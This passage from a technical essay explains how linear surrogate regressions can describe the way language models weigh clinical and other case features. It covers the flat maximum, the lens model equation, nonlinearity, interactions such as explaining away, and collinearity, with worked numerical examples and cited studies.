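| Students' grades, judged in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Students' grades, judged in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by the faculty | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

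Random weights did about as well as the experts' weights for the psychiatric patients and better for the students. Equal weights on standardised features did better still. In three of the four tasks, they outperformed a regression fitted to real outcomes, because there were too few students to estimate the regression's weights reliably.

Dawes explains these results by a *flat maximum*, meaning that weights can be some way from the best ones without making the predictions much worse. For example, suppose two standardised features, X and Y, are uncorrelated. The scores X + 2Y and 2X + Y give opposite orders of importance for the features, yet the scores have a correlation of 0.80. If X and Y have a correlation of 0.5, the correlation between the scores rises to 0.93.

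The flat maximum also helps explain why Han and colleagues' three surrogates ranked the UK Biobank participants about equally well despite their very different coefficients. All three gave the main risk factors the right sign, which may be most of what ranking patients requires.

According to Dawes, the experts' contribution is knowing which features to look at and how to code them. In a study by Hillel Einhorn, doctors coded biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients survived, but a regression on the features the doctors had coded did.

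Coding may also account for the one published exception to bootstrapping that Dawes knew of. Robert Libby asked 43 loan officers to predict which of 60 companies would go bankrupt, based on five financial ratios. The officers were right 74% of the time and the equations fitted to their judgments 72%, and 77% of the officers outperformed their own equations. Several of the ratios had very lopsided distributions. When Goldberg rescaled them and refitted the equations to the same judgments, 72% of the equations outperformed the officers.

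### Why linear equations fit so well

Dawes gave three reasons in 1972. The most important is that the features in these studies are *conditionally monotone*, meaning that each one moves the answer in only one direction, whatever the others are. A higher score for paranoia makes psychosis more likely in every kind of patient, though perhaps by different amounts. Dawes and Len Rorer simulated many nonlinear rules with this property and found that linear equations approximated them closely.

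Yntema and Torgerson (1961) showed that a linear equation can closely approximate a formula made up only of products. They assigned values to ellipses by the formula ij + jk + ik, where i, j and k stood for size, shape and shade. Two of these properties had six levels and one had five. People learned to estimate the values from feedback, and their estimates correlated 0.84 with the true values. Equations fitted to the estimates correlated 0.89 with the true values, and an equation that gave the three properties equal weight correlated 0.97.

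No property has a fixed effect in the formula. If the levels are numbered 1 to 6 and 1 to 5, one more step on a six-level property adds between 2 and 11 points, depending on the other two properties. A linear equation gives every such step the average, 6.5 points. Yet it leaves less than 6% of the variation unexplained, because all the effects are positive and every combination occurs equally often. The correlation of 0.97 alone would give no reason to suspect that the rule multiplies the levels.

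Dawes's other two reasons concern errors. Random error in the judgments shrinks all standardised coefficients by the same factor, so their relative sizes stay the same on average. Error in the features turns sharp thresholds into gradual changes. If a doctor treats every fever above 38 °C but the thermometers are often half a degree off, the share of patients treated rises gradually with the true temperature, and a straight line fits a gradual rise better than a step.

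Clinical findings are often conditionally monotone, especially when researchers choose established risk factors. We should therefore expect a surrogate's R² to be fairly high whether or not the language model adds up evidence. Blurring matters less for language models than for clinicians, because the prompt states the patient's exact temperature and any threshold the model uses stays sharp.

### When the weights are enough

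Hoffman did not think it a defect that the equations were paramorphic. A chemist can work with the formula CaCO₃ without knowing the crystal structure. Similarly, an equation that predicts a clinician's judgments is a useful description even if nothing in the clinician's mind corresponds to it, because it only has to be accurate to forecast the clinician's judgment of the next patient.

The weights alone can also be enough to compare judges. If two clinicians rate the same cases and one's equation has a much larger weight for age, they respond differently to age, however each of them reasons. Ganzach (2000), in *The weighing of pathological and non-pathological information in clinical judgment*, used Meehl's data to compare the linear equations for the psychologists with one for the actual diagnoses, and showed that the psychologists gave too much weight to signs of illness relative to signs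 of health. The race multipliers for kidney function are useful in the same way, because the difference between GPT-4 and Gemini matters whatever calculation produced it.

The flat maximum limits such comparisons because very different weights can produce nearly the same answers. The answers then don't determine the weights precisely, particularly when there are few cases or the features overlap. Goldberg also thought researchers had gone too far, "probably somewhat inappropriately", in using the equations to explain how clinicians combine information.

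### The lens model equation

Hammond and colleagues derived a formula in 1964 that connects how well a linear equation fits a judge with how accurate the judge is. It comes from the *lens model* of the psychologist Egon Brunswik, in which a judge can't see the true state of a patient directly and has to infer it from imperfect signs, as if through a lens. The formula requires two regressions on the same features and cases, one to predict the real outcomes and one to predict the judge's answers. In the form that Ledyard Tucker gave it, it reads

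r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²).

| Term | Definition | Average psychologist in Goldberg's study |
|---|---|---|
| r | Correlation between the judge's answers and the outcomes (accuracy) | 0.28 |
| Re | Correlation between the outcomes and the equation that predicts them | 0.46 |
| Rs | Correlation between the judge's answers and the equation that predicts them | 0.77 |
| G | Correlation between the outputs of the two equations | 0.68 |
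| C | Correlation between the residuals of the two equations | 0.08 |

When the judge is a language model, the equation fitted to its answers is the global surrogate, and Rs² is the surrogate's R² on the cases used to fit it. The formula therefore includes both fidelity (Rs) and accuracy (r).

For Goldberg's psychologists, the linear part is 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.77 = 0.24 and the other part is 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64 = 0.05. Their sum is 0.29, close to the observed 0.28 (the terms are rounded averages). The accuracy of a judge's equation is G·Re, here 0.31, because the equation fits its own outputs perfectly, leaving no residuals.

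C shows whether the part of the judgment that the surrogate leaves out adds to the doctor's accuracy. Suppose a doctor has G = 0.8, Re = 0.6 and Rs = 0.8. The doctor's accuracy is then r = 0.384 + 0.48 × C, and the surrogate's accuracy is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

| C | Doctor's accuracy | Accuracy of the doctor's equation |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.14 | 0.48 |
| 0 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.48 |

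If C is 0.5, the doctor tends to estimate a higher risk than the linear equation does for patients whose actual risk is higher than a linear equation predicts. Perhaps the doctor knows that two findings mean more together than separately, or has noticed something that isn't on the list of features. If C is zero, the doctor's departures from the equation are noise or follow patterns unrelated to the outcome. R² is 0.64 for all of these doctors, so it can't be used to tell them apart. C can also be low for a very good doctor, because much of what happens to patients is due to chance.

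The formula gives a more definite answer about Eshbaugh's insurance example. The R² values of 0.78 for the regression on costs, 0.92 for the surrogate and 0.87 for the network correspond to Re = 0.88, Rs = 0.96 and r of at least 0.93. Even with G = 1, the linear part of r is only 0.85. If the three values describe the same cases, C must be above 0.6, which means the 8% of the network's variation that the surrogate left out was closely related to real costs.

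### The same analysis on language models

Two studies from 2026 have applied this approach to language models, but neither is medical. A medical version would need the features, the real outcome and the language model's answer for the same patients.

*Whose Alignment?* (Weller and Barkett, 2026) compared the weights that language models give to the features of a case with those of the institutions whose decisions the models were asked to make. One test used 1,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights about the right to a fair trial, coded on 45 yes-or-no features. Weller and Barkett fitted logistic regressions to the court's decisions and to those of ten models, then compared the coefficients by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 if two sets of weights have the same proportions, 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if they tend to oppose each other. For linear regressions on standardised,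 uncorrelated features, it equals G. Similarity to the court ranged from −0.21 for GPT-5.4-nano to 0.84 for GPT-5.4-mini, and models whose weights were more similar to the court's were also more accurate.

The other test used old consumer credit decisions from Germany, with 20 features per applicant. The results for five models show how far fidelity and accuracy can diverge.

| Model | Decisions predictable from the features (AUC) | Agreement with the lender | Similarity of weights | Applicants accepted |
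|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.907 | 53.5% | 0.06 | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.930 | 48.3% | −0.03 | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.944 | 44.2% | −0.25 | 50.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.939 | 48.8% | −0.04 | 37.5% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 0.930 | 52.5% | 0.03 | 5.5% |

The AUC, which is read on the same scale as the C-index, is the probability that the equation gives a higher score to a randomly chosen applicant whom the model accepted than to one whom it rejected. The equations predicted the models' decisions very well. But the models agreed with the lender about as often as random guessing would, since the lender classified half of the applicants in this comparison as good risks. In the terms of the lens model, Rs was high, meaning that the models weighted the features consistently, and G was close to zero, meaning that they did not weight them as the lender had.

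A model can disagree with this lender without being at fault, because the old decisions gave weight to applicants' sex and to whether they were foreign workers. When Weller and Barkett put the lender's weights into the prompt, the models' weights moved towards them for loan duration and credit amount but not for sex or foreign-worker status. The models' self-reported weights were again unreliable. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated foreign-worker status as highly important in 56.8% of cases, although the fitted coefficients showed that the models used it less than the lender did.

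*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) used the full lens model equation to study post-training, the later stages of training that turn a language model into an assistant. In one task, models classified German chat messages as written by a person or by an AI. Laubrock coded 300 messages on 34 properties, such as word length and the number of adjectives. Before post-training, G was between −0.28 and −0.04 for most models. Afterwards, it was −0.49 for Gemma 3 4B, −0.58 for Gemma 3 12B and −0.57 for Apertus. It fell from −0.53 to −0.61 for Qwen3 and rose to 0.37 for OLMo 2.

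A negative G means that a model treats the properties as evidence for the wrong answer. Several post-trained models treated long words and adjectives as signs of an AI, but people used more of them in these messages. A surrogate of such a model would be informative because it would reproduce the mistake. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity could distinguish the human messages from the AI ones, so the models had information that they didn't use in their answers. The regression could not have revealed this because it was fitted only to the answers.

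On the task of classifying hotel reviews as genuine or fake, post-training lowered G from 0.83 to 0.26 in Gemma 3 4B and raised it from 0.17 to 0.53 in Qwen3. Laubrock cautions that many of the text properties are correlated, so the analysis shows which properties the answers correlate with but not which ones cause them. A researcher has to change the inputs to find the causes.

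## Curves, thresholds and findings that act together

A linear surrogate describes a target model exactly if the model applies Bayes' rule and the findings are independent both among people with the disease and among people without it. The log-odds of the disease are then a weighted sum of the findings, and a regression on log-odds recovers the weights whatever the mix of patients. Most problems with linear surrogates come from target models that don't work this way.

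### When adding up is exactly right

Let D be the disease and x₁ to xₖ the findings, each coded 1 if present and 0 if absent. Bayes' rule says that

P(D | x) / P(not D | x) = P(D) / P(not D) × P(x | D) / P(x | not D).

Independence within each group lets us split the last fraction into one *likelihood ratio* per finding. Taking logarithms then gives

log-odds of D given x = log-odds of D + Σ ln [P(xⱼ | D) / P(xⱼ | not D)].

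Each term in the sum takes one value if the finding is present and another if it is absent, so it is linear in xⱼ. *What to Expect of Classifiers?* (2019) uses this to show that logistic regression can reproduce such a model exactly. The coefficient of a finding is the log likelihood ratio for its presence minus the log likelihood ratio for its absence.

Suppose 60% of people with a disease have a finding, and 20% of people without the disease have it. The likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.2 = 3 if the finding is present and 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 if it is absent, so the coefficient is ln 3 − ln 0.5 = ln 6, or 1.79. This is larger than ln 3, or 1.10, because the coefficient compares a patient who has the finding with one who doesn't, while the ratio of 3 compares a patient who has it with one whose status is unknown. A doctor who looked up the ratio of 3 and expected a coefficient of ln 3 might wrongly conclude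 that the model overrates the finding.

The sum also implies that the prior affects only the intercept. In *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values* (2026), the prior cancels when one patient's log-odds are subtracted from another's. So if the language model follows Bayes' rule, adding "this disease is common in this clinic" to every prompt should not change the surrogate's coefficients for the findings.

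Medical findings are often not independent. *A Novel Bayesian General Medical Diagnostic Assistant Achieves Superior Accuracy* gives the example of a painful knee. Swelling and redness are both signs of an inflamed joint, so they tend to occur together in arthritis, but a slipped disc in the lower back can cause knee pain without either. The table shows made-up shares of patients with knee pain.

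| | Both | Swelling only | Redness only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arthritis | 50% | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| Other causes | 4% | 16% | 16% | 64% |
| Likelihood ratio | 12.5 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Taken separately, each finding occurs in 60% of the arthritis patients and 20% of the others, as in the previous example. If the findings were independent, swelling without redness would have a likelihood ratio of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 and favour arthritis. In the table its ratio is 0.63, so it counts against arthritis. A model that used these figures correctly would multiply the odds by 1.3 for swelling in a patient without redness and by 20 in a patient with it, so no single coefficient for swelling can match both.

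Similarly, *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* points out that knowing how a temperature reading and a laboratory test each relate to infection separately isn't generally enough to combine the two well.

Dependence doesn't always spoil the sum, however. The interaction in log-odds is the difference between the two groups in how strongly the findings go together, measured by

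ln [(both × neither) / (swelling only × redness only)].

The log odds ratio between swelling and redness is ln 15 for the arthritis patients and ln 1 for the others, so the interaction is 2.7. If the two findings were equally strongly associated in both groups, the log-odds of arthritis would be exactly additive, although each finding would multiply the odds by about 3.1 instead of 6. *Induction of Selective Bayesian Classifiers* (2013) mentions symptoms that are more common in older people, whether or not they are ill. This kind of correlation may change the coefficients without making a linear equation wrong.

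### Curves

Even a single measurement can have a nonlinear effect. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) gives the log likelihood ratio for a measurement that is normally distributed in each of two groups. This ratio is a linear function of the measurement only if the measurement has the same variance in both groups.

Potassium in the blood is dangerous when it is too high and also when it is too low, because either can disturb the heart's rhythm. Suppose it averages 4.25 mmol/L in people with and without a rhythm disturbance, but has a standard deviation of 1.0 in the first group and 0.5 in the second. For a reading at distance x from the average, the log likelihood ratio is

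ln(0.5/1.0) + x²/(2 × 0.5²) − x²/(2 × 1.0²) = −0.69 + 1.5x².

An average potassium reading halves the odds of a disturbance, and a reading 1 mmol/L above or below average multiplies them by 2.2. The predictions of a target model that handled potassium perfectly would therefore follow a U-shaped curve.

The simplest such curve is y = x², and the slope of the best line through it is the covariance of x and y divided by the variance of x. If the cases are spread evenly from −1 to 1, the fall on the left cancels the rise on the right, so the slope is 0 and R² is 0. If they are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the slope is

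(1/4 − 1/2 × 1/3) / (1/12) = 1,

and R² is 0.94. The curve is the same in both cases.

Now suppose the target model's answer is 5 + 20x² per cent, where x is again the distance from 4.25. This gives 5% at 4.25 mmol/L and 50% at either 2.75 or 5.75. If potassium values are spread evenly over that range, the surrogate's coefficient is zero, and a reader would conclude that the model ignores potassium. The coefficient is +30 percentage points per mmol/L among kidney patients with values from 4.25 to 5.75, and −30 among patients whose diuretics have lowered their potassium to between 2.75 and 4.25.

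Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014) proved in *Models as Approximations, Part I* that, in general, the coefficients of the best linear approximation depend on the case distribution if and only if the target is not linear. Two studies can therefore use the same target model and features, make no mistakes, and still report different coefficients. Buja and colleagues add that such differences are easy to spot with one feature but almost impossible to diagnose with many if the studies describe each feature's distribution only on its own.

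Buja, Berk and colleagues (2016), in *Models as Approximations — Part II*, extend the idea to other kinds of regression, including logistic regression. They call a coefficient *well specified* if it stays the same when the case distribution changes. By this definition the +30 for kidney patients is not well specified. The line still fits them with an R² of 0.94 because any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough range.

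Curvature also makes the coefficients vary from sample to sample, even without noise in the answers. If two researchers each draw 100 patients at random and query a model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt, their lines will differ because their patients lie at different points on the curve. So a surrogate built at temperature zero still needs standard errors, and the usual formula can make them too large or too small. The clustered formula described earlier, with each patient as a separate group, allows for curvature. In Buja and colleagues' regression on 505 Los Angeles neighbourhoods, this type of formula gave a standard error 1.8 times as large as the usual formula did for one feature and 0.58 times as large for another.

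### Thresholds

Doctors' rules often use cut-offs, such as the extra point for age over 65 in the revised Geneva score, and a language model may have learned some of them. Suppose a model answers 10% for everyone up to 65 and 30% for everyone older. If the patients' ages are spread evenly from 45 to 85, the surrogate's coefficient for age is 0.75 percentage points per year, with an R² of 0.75. But one more year raises the model's answer by 20 points for a patient turning 66 and doesn't change it for anyone else. If the surrogate is fitted only to patients over 65, its coefficient for age is zero.

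### Do the proportions matter?

Buja and colleagues' result implies that Han and colleagues could safely assign each condition to half of their simulated patients only if the language model's answers were linear in the risk factors.

GPT-4's answers can't be entirely linear. The linear equation fitted to them gives a healthy 40-year-old woman a risk below −10%. GPT-4's own answer presumably can't be less than zero, so the equation is at least 10 points too low for her. GPT-4's answers must therefore flatten out among healthy people.

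The simulated patients also differ most from real ones in how few of them are healthy. In the UK Biobank, 4.5% of participants have diabetes, 18.4% have treated high blood pressure, 12.6% have abnormal blood fats, 1.2% have atrial fibrillation and 1.0% have chronic kidney disease. The average participant has fewer than 0.4 of these five conditions from the prompt, while the average simulated patient has 2.5. GPT-4's coefficient of 14.6 points for diabetes is therefore the average effect in people who typically have two of the other four.

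To see how much this could matter, suppose a model starts from a risk of 5% and multiplies it by 1.5 for each of the five conditions a person has. Diabetes then adds 2.5 points for a person with none of the other conditions. Among patients who have each condition with a probability of one half, the surrogate's coefficient for diabetes is 2.5 × 1.25⁴ = 6.1 points. With the Biobank proportions, and assuming that the conditions occur independently, it is only 2.9 points. A larger dataset would only make the estimate of 6.1 more precise.

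Simulating equal proportions still makes sense, because at the Biobank's rate of 1.0%, only about 200 of 20,000 patients would have chronic kidney disease, too few for a precise coefficient. A researcher can keep the balanced patients and weight them in the regression so that the weighted proportions match a real population. The drawback is that only one in 32 simulated patients, about 625, has none of the five conditions, and these patients would carry roughly two thirds of the weight.

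### When both findings are needed

Suppose a target model gives malaria a probability of 0.85 if the patient has a fever and has recently visited a malaria region, and 0.05 otherwise. The two findings are independent, and each occurs with frequency q. Fever raises the probability by 0.8 in travellers and has no effect in other patients, so its coefficient in the linear surrogate is the average effect, 0.8q. The coefficient for travel is the same, and the intercept is 0.05 − 0.8q².

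The variance of the model's answers is 0.64q²(1 − q²). The linear equation accounts for 2 × (0.8q)² × q(1 − q) of it, so

R² = 2q³(1 − q) / [q²(1 − q²)] = 2q/(1 + q).

| Frequency q | Each coefficient | R² | Output, both findings | Output, one finding | Output, neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.12 | −0.60 |

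All three rows describe the same unchanged model. A reader would think from the first row that fever hardly matters, and from the last that it adds 72 points by itself. The first row is less dangerous because its R² of 0.18 is an obvious warning. The last row has an R² of 0.95, yet its equation gives a probability of −0.60 for a patient with neither finding. Such patients make up only 1% of the cases, so they barely affect the fit.

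Converting the model's answers to log-odds would change the units of the equation but leave R² the same, because the model gives only two different answers.

The same algebra explains why R² is so insensitive to combinations of findings. If A and B are two independent findings with frequencies p and q, their product can be written as

AB = qA + pB − pq + (A − p)(B − q).

The first three terms are linear, so the surrogate fits them with its coefficients and intercept. Only the last term is left over, and its variance, p(1 − p) × q(1 − q), is never more than 1/16. Liu and Yang lowered the log-odds by 1.0 for subgroups such as women who had lost half of their visual field. If half of the patients are women and one in six has lost half of the visual field, the leftover variance is 0.25 × 0.139, or about 0.035. If the model's log-odds have a variance of 2, this flaw lowers R² by less than 0.02.

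### When one diagnosis explains a symptom away

Interactions also arise when two diseases can cause the same symptom. If a patient has the symptom and we learn that one disease is present, the other becomes less likely because the first already explains the symptom. Psychologists and computer scientists call this *explaining away*.

The usual formula for such cases is the *noisy-OR*. Each disease that is present has some chance of causing the symptom, and so do background causes. The symptom is absent only if all of them fail to cause it:

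P(symptom) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m₁)^c₁ (1 − m₂)^c₂,

where b is the background rate, m₁ and m₂ are the strengths of the two diseases, and c₁ and c₂ are 1 if the disease is present and 0 if not.

Let each disease have a prior probability of 0.1 and a strength of 0.9, and let the background rate be 0.05. The symptom then has a probability of 0.05 with neither disease, 0.905 with one and 0.9905 with both. If the symptom is present and the second disease has been ruled out, the probability of the first disease is

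0.1 × 0.905 / (0.1 × 0.905 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.67.

The table gives the probability of the first disease in every situation.

| | Second disease ruled out | Second disease unknown | Second disease confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom present | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Symptom absent | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Symptom unknown | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

If the patient has the symptom, the probability is 0.67 when the second disease has been ruled out and 0.11 when it has been confirmed. If the symptom is absent or nobody has checked for it, the second disease doesn't change the probability.

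A linear surrogate has one coefficient for the second disease. If the cases contain equal numbers of the four combinations of symptom and second disease, that coefficient is −1.40 in log-odds, so the surrogate divides the odds of the first disease by about 4 whether or not the symptom is present. The target model divides them by about 16 if the symptom is present and doesn't change them if it is absent. The surrogate still has an R² of 0.89 despite this difference.

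Changing the output scale removes some interactions, but it can't remove this one. The second disease changes the answer in one row of the table but not in another, and any conversion would keep equal answers equal and different answers different. Predicting in the opposite direction, from diseases to symptom, is easier because the noisy-OR is exactly linear if the output is ln(1 − P). The logarithm turns its product into a sum.

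Many language models explain away. In *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs*, Dettki (2025) asked 30 of them for probabilities in situations with two possible causes of one effect. Twenty-seven showed explaining away, and 24 showed more of it than human participants did. But GPT-3.5 and an early Gemini Pro showed none in *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (2025).

*Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) reports that adding irrelevant text to the prompts weakened explaining away in many models. Asking the models to reason step by step largely restored it. Long clinical notes contain plenty of irrelevant text, so the strength of the interaction may depend on how the researcher writes up the cases.

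The noisy-OR formula was a good surrogate in these experiments. Dettki fitted three or four numbers per model and predicted the answers to questions left out of the fit, with an R² of up to 0.99 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This shows that a language model's answers can follow a short nonlinear formula, but the result may not carry over to medicine because the stories came from economics, sociology and the weather.

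### Detecting the problem

The usual tool is a residual plot, which shows the residuals against one feature at a time. In the potassium example, the residuals would be positive at both ends of the range and negative in the middle. For the malaria rule with q = 0.5, however, these plots would not reveal the misfit. The residuals are +0.20 for patients with both findings or neither, and −0.20 for patients with only one, so they average zero with and without fever and with and without travel. To see the pattern, the researcher has to average the residuals separately for each combination of the two findings.

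Buja and colleagues warn that residuals can look good even when the equation is wrong. They cite theoretical results showing that, with many features, the residuals tend to roughly follow the distribution the regression assumes, whatever the true errors are like.

A more direct check, based on the definition of a well-specified coefficient, is to refit the surrogate on a different distribution of cases and see which coefficients change. Han and colleagues have published their simulated patients and the models' answers, so anyone could do this without new queries. Of the 20,000 patients, about 3,750 should have at most one of the five conditions. If the diabetes coefficient in this group were far from 14.6, that would show that the effect of diabetes depends on the patient's other conditions.

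### Repairs and what they cost

A *product term* is an extra feature made by multiplying two others. Adding fever × travel to the malaria surrogate gives

output = 0.05 + 0 × fever + 0 × travel + 0.8 × fever × travel,

which is exact for every case distribution. In the explaining-away example, the log-odds become −4.50 + 5.20 × symptom + 0 × second disease − 2.81 × symptom × second disease. The cost is that a coefficient no longer has a meaning by itself. The zero for fever now means that fever has no effect in people who haven't travelled, and a reader who skips the product term will conclude that the model ignores fever.

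Twenty features form 190 pairs, so a researcher has to choose which products to include. For logistic regression, *Asymmetric Independence Model for Detecting Interactions between Variables* (2015) describes the standard test, which takes twice the difference in log-likelihood between the equations with and without the product. Testing 190 pairs at the usual 5% level would produce nine or ten false alarms even if no interactions existed. With 20,000 patients, very small interactions are also likely to be statistically significant. The size of a product's coefficient is therefore a better guide to whether to include it than its significance.

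*Splines* let a linear surrogate fit curved relationships. The simplest is a broken line, with one slope below a chosen value and another above it, like the creatinine terms in Han and colleagues' kidney equation. For women, the slope in that equation changes at 0.7 mg/dL. The table shows how much doubling creatinine lowers the estimated filtration rate on each side of that value.

| | Below 0.7 mg/dL | Above 0.7 mg/dL |
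|---|---|---|
| 2021 formula | 15% | 56% |
| GPT-4 | 23% | 52% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45% | 53% |

GPT-4's line has roughly the same bend as the formula's, while Claude's is almost straight. Claude's predictions therefore change much more than the formula's between low creatinine values. A single slope would have hidden this difference. A line with one bend needs one extra coefficient and is still easy to read, but the coefficients of a smooth spline with several bends mean little individually, so the reader needs a graph.

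An *additive model* goes further and gives every feature its own curve:

output = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ).

A generalized additive model handles potassium and the age threshold, provided its curves can bend sharply enough. A reader has to look at one graph per measurement instead of one number, but can still consider each feature separately. Because the model adds up the features' separate effects, it can't represent the malaria rule or explaining away any better than a linear equation can.

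The last common fix is to fit a separate surrogate for each group of patients, as in the lung experiment. GPT-4 lowered its estimate of the volume of air breathed out in the first second by 0.26 litres for Black men but only 0.07 litres for Black women, and a single equation would have shown roughly the average. Each equation stays linear, but two groups need twice as many coefficients, and dividing patients by several conditions at once soon produces too many equations to compare.

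Separate equations can also suggest a difference that doesn't exist. Berk, Buja and colleagues (2018), in *Assumption Lean Regression*, imagine a study in which income depends on education along the same curve for men and women, but their levels of education differ. The fitted slopes then differ, and an analyst might wrongly conclude that education affects income differently for men and women. The potassium coefficients of +30 and −30 are an extreme case, since the target model treats kidney patients and patients on diuretics identically. Before comparing groups, a researcher should give them the same distribution of the other features, which is easy with simulated patients.

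Berk and colleagues also warn that searching for terms that improve the fit invalidates the usual standard errors and tests, and often produces equations that overfit the data. This is less of a problem for surrogates than for most regressions, because the researcher can query the target model about new patients and test the final equation on those. Berk and colleagues defend keeping a simple linear equation in some cases, as long as everyone treats it as an approximation. For a surrogate, that means publishing the case distribution along with the coefficients.

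### Interactions measured in language models

How common are interactions in language models? Researchers have measured them mostly between the words or sentences of a single text. They mask some of the words, record the model's output, and repeat this with other words masked. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) defines the interaction in log-odds. For two words it is

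v(both) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither),

where v is the log-odds that the model generates the correct answer when only the words in brackets remain unmasked. Applied to surgery and leg swelling in the embolism example, the same formula gives 0.20 + 1.39 + 0.85 − 2.20 = 0.24, which is the difference between the two effects of surgery on the log-odds scale.

The number of possible combinations doubles with every added word, so nobody can measure them all in a long text. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) made the search practical for texts of about 1,000 words by assuming that only a few combinations matter. It uses an error-correcting code, the kind that recovers messages from noisy signals, to choose which words to mask, so it can identify the important combinations from relatively few outputs. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", SPEX finds that "never"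 and "fails" act together, while methods that score one word at a time treat each as positive. On long texts, SPEX reproduced the models' outputs up to about 20% better than those methods.

SPEX still needs about 20,000 queries to find interactions among up to five parts of a text with 100 parts. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs about a tenth as many. It fits a large set of decision trees to the model's outputs, then extracts the interactions from the trees. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) shortens the second step by reading the interaction scores directly from the trees.

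Butler and colleagues found that the fidelity of a linear equation levelled off as they added queries, while that of ProxySPEX kept rising, so the linear equation's errors did not come from a lack of data. They also found that interactions are mostly hierarchical. If a combination was important, more than 80% of the smaller combinations made by leaving out one member were important too. About 200 terms matched the fidelity of the full set of trees. That is few compared with the number of possible combinations, but far too many for a person to read.

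The strongest interactions also seem to be the simplest. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) compared models from several families. For each predicted word, it found 2 to 22 interactions that the models shared and 58 to 78 that they did not. The shared interactions involved fewer words and had much stronger effects. A short list of product terms might therefore capture much of what different models have in common, while leaving out many weak effects specific to each model.

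These counts don't translate directly into interactions between clinical features. The words "no" and "fever" interact strongly in a note, but the interaction disappears once a researcher codes the note as fever = 0. None of these experiments used medical cases. Each explanation also applies to only one text, as in LIME.

Butler and colleagues' method would still work on a table of coded patients. A researcher could fit trees to the target model's answers, extract the largest interactions, and add only those to the linear equation as product terms. If clinical interactions are hierarchical too, the search can start with pairs of features that each have a clear effect individually. If eight of 20 features do, there are 28 pairs to check instead of 190.

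## Overlapping, missing and wrongly extracted features

A surrogate can be misleading even when the target model simply adds up findings, because the regression uses only the features on the researcher's list. Some of those features may nearly duplicate each other. The list may also omit something the model responds to, or contain values that don't match the text.

### Features that move together

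Fasting blood sugar and HbA1c both reflect how much sugar is in a patient's blood, so they tend to rise and fall together. Suppose their correlation is 0.98, and the target model's answer rises by 2 percentage points per standard deviation of each. The regression can separate the two effects only by comparing patients whose values diverge, and there are hardly any. Statisticians call this problem *collinearity*.

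For two standardised features with correlation ρ, the standard error of each coefficient is roughly

σ / √(n(1 − ρ²)),

where n is the number of patients and σ is the typical size of the residuals. With 200 patients and residuals of 6 points, the standard error is 0.4 if the features are uncorrelated but 2.1 if ρ is 0.98. One sample of patients might give coefficients of 4.3 and −0.3, and another 0.5 and 3.5. Each coefficient would have the wrong sign in about one sample in six. Their sum would stay close to 4, with a standard error of only 0.4, so the surrogate's outputs and R² would barely change. If the answers were exactly linear and free of noise and rounding, there would be no residuals, and the regression would recover both coefficients despite the overlap.

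*The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* (Sharma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends this analysis to many features. With two features, the variance of their sum is proportional to 1 + ρ and the variance of their difference to 1 − ρ, which here are 1.98 and 0.02. Least squares in effect divides by these variances, so it amplifies noise in the difference far more than noise in the sum. In two physics datasets, with 60 and 81 features, Sharma and colleagues found that physically similar features received weights of opposite sign.

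In the dementia regression of Kashyap and colleagues, which predicts recorded diagnoses rather than a model's answers, poor concentration was among the strongest predictors that a patient did *not* have dementia. This is hard to explain clinically. Overlap among the 254 statements may be the reason, although extraction errors could have the same effect.

High correlation makes feature rankings least reliable when the features also have similar effects. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers trained 50 tree-based models on breast cancer data and ranked the features by SHAP values, which divide each prediction among the features. Two measures of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places in 48% of comparisons. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, swapped places in only 2%.

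Ridge regression makes the coefficients more stable but spreads weight among overlapping features. If the target model used only HbA1c, with a weight of 1, a surrogate fitted to 200 patients with a ridge penalty of λ = 20 would give HbA1c a weight of about 0.56 and fasting blood sugar about 0.39. Sharma and colleagues also warn that changing the strength of the penalty can change the pattern of weights while hardly changing the predictions.

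Lee, Han and Woo (2026), in *Interpretable depression assessment using a large language model*, dealt with overlapping features in another way, ranking them by *structure coefficient*, the correlation between a feature and the regression's output. They had Llama 3.1 70B score interview transcripts on 23 questions, such as how much the person expressed trouble sleeping, and used the scores as features in a linear regression. The regression predicts the patients' own answers to a depression questionnaire, so it isn't a surrogate either. Depressed mood ranked first, with a structure coefficient of 0.89.

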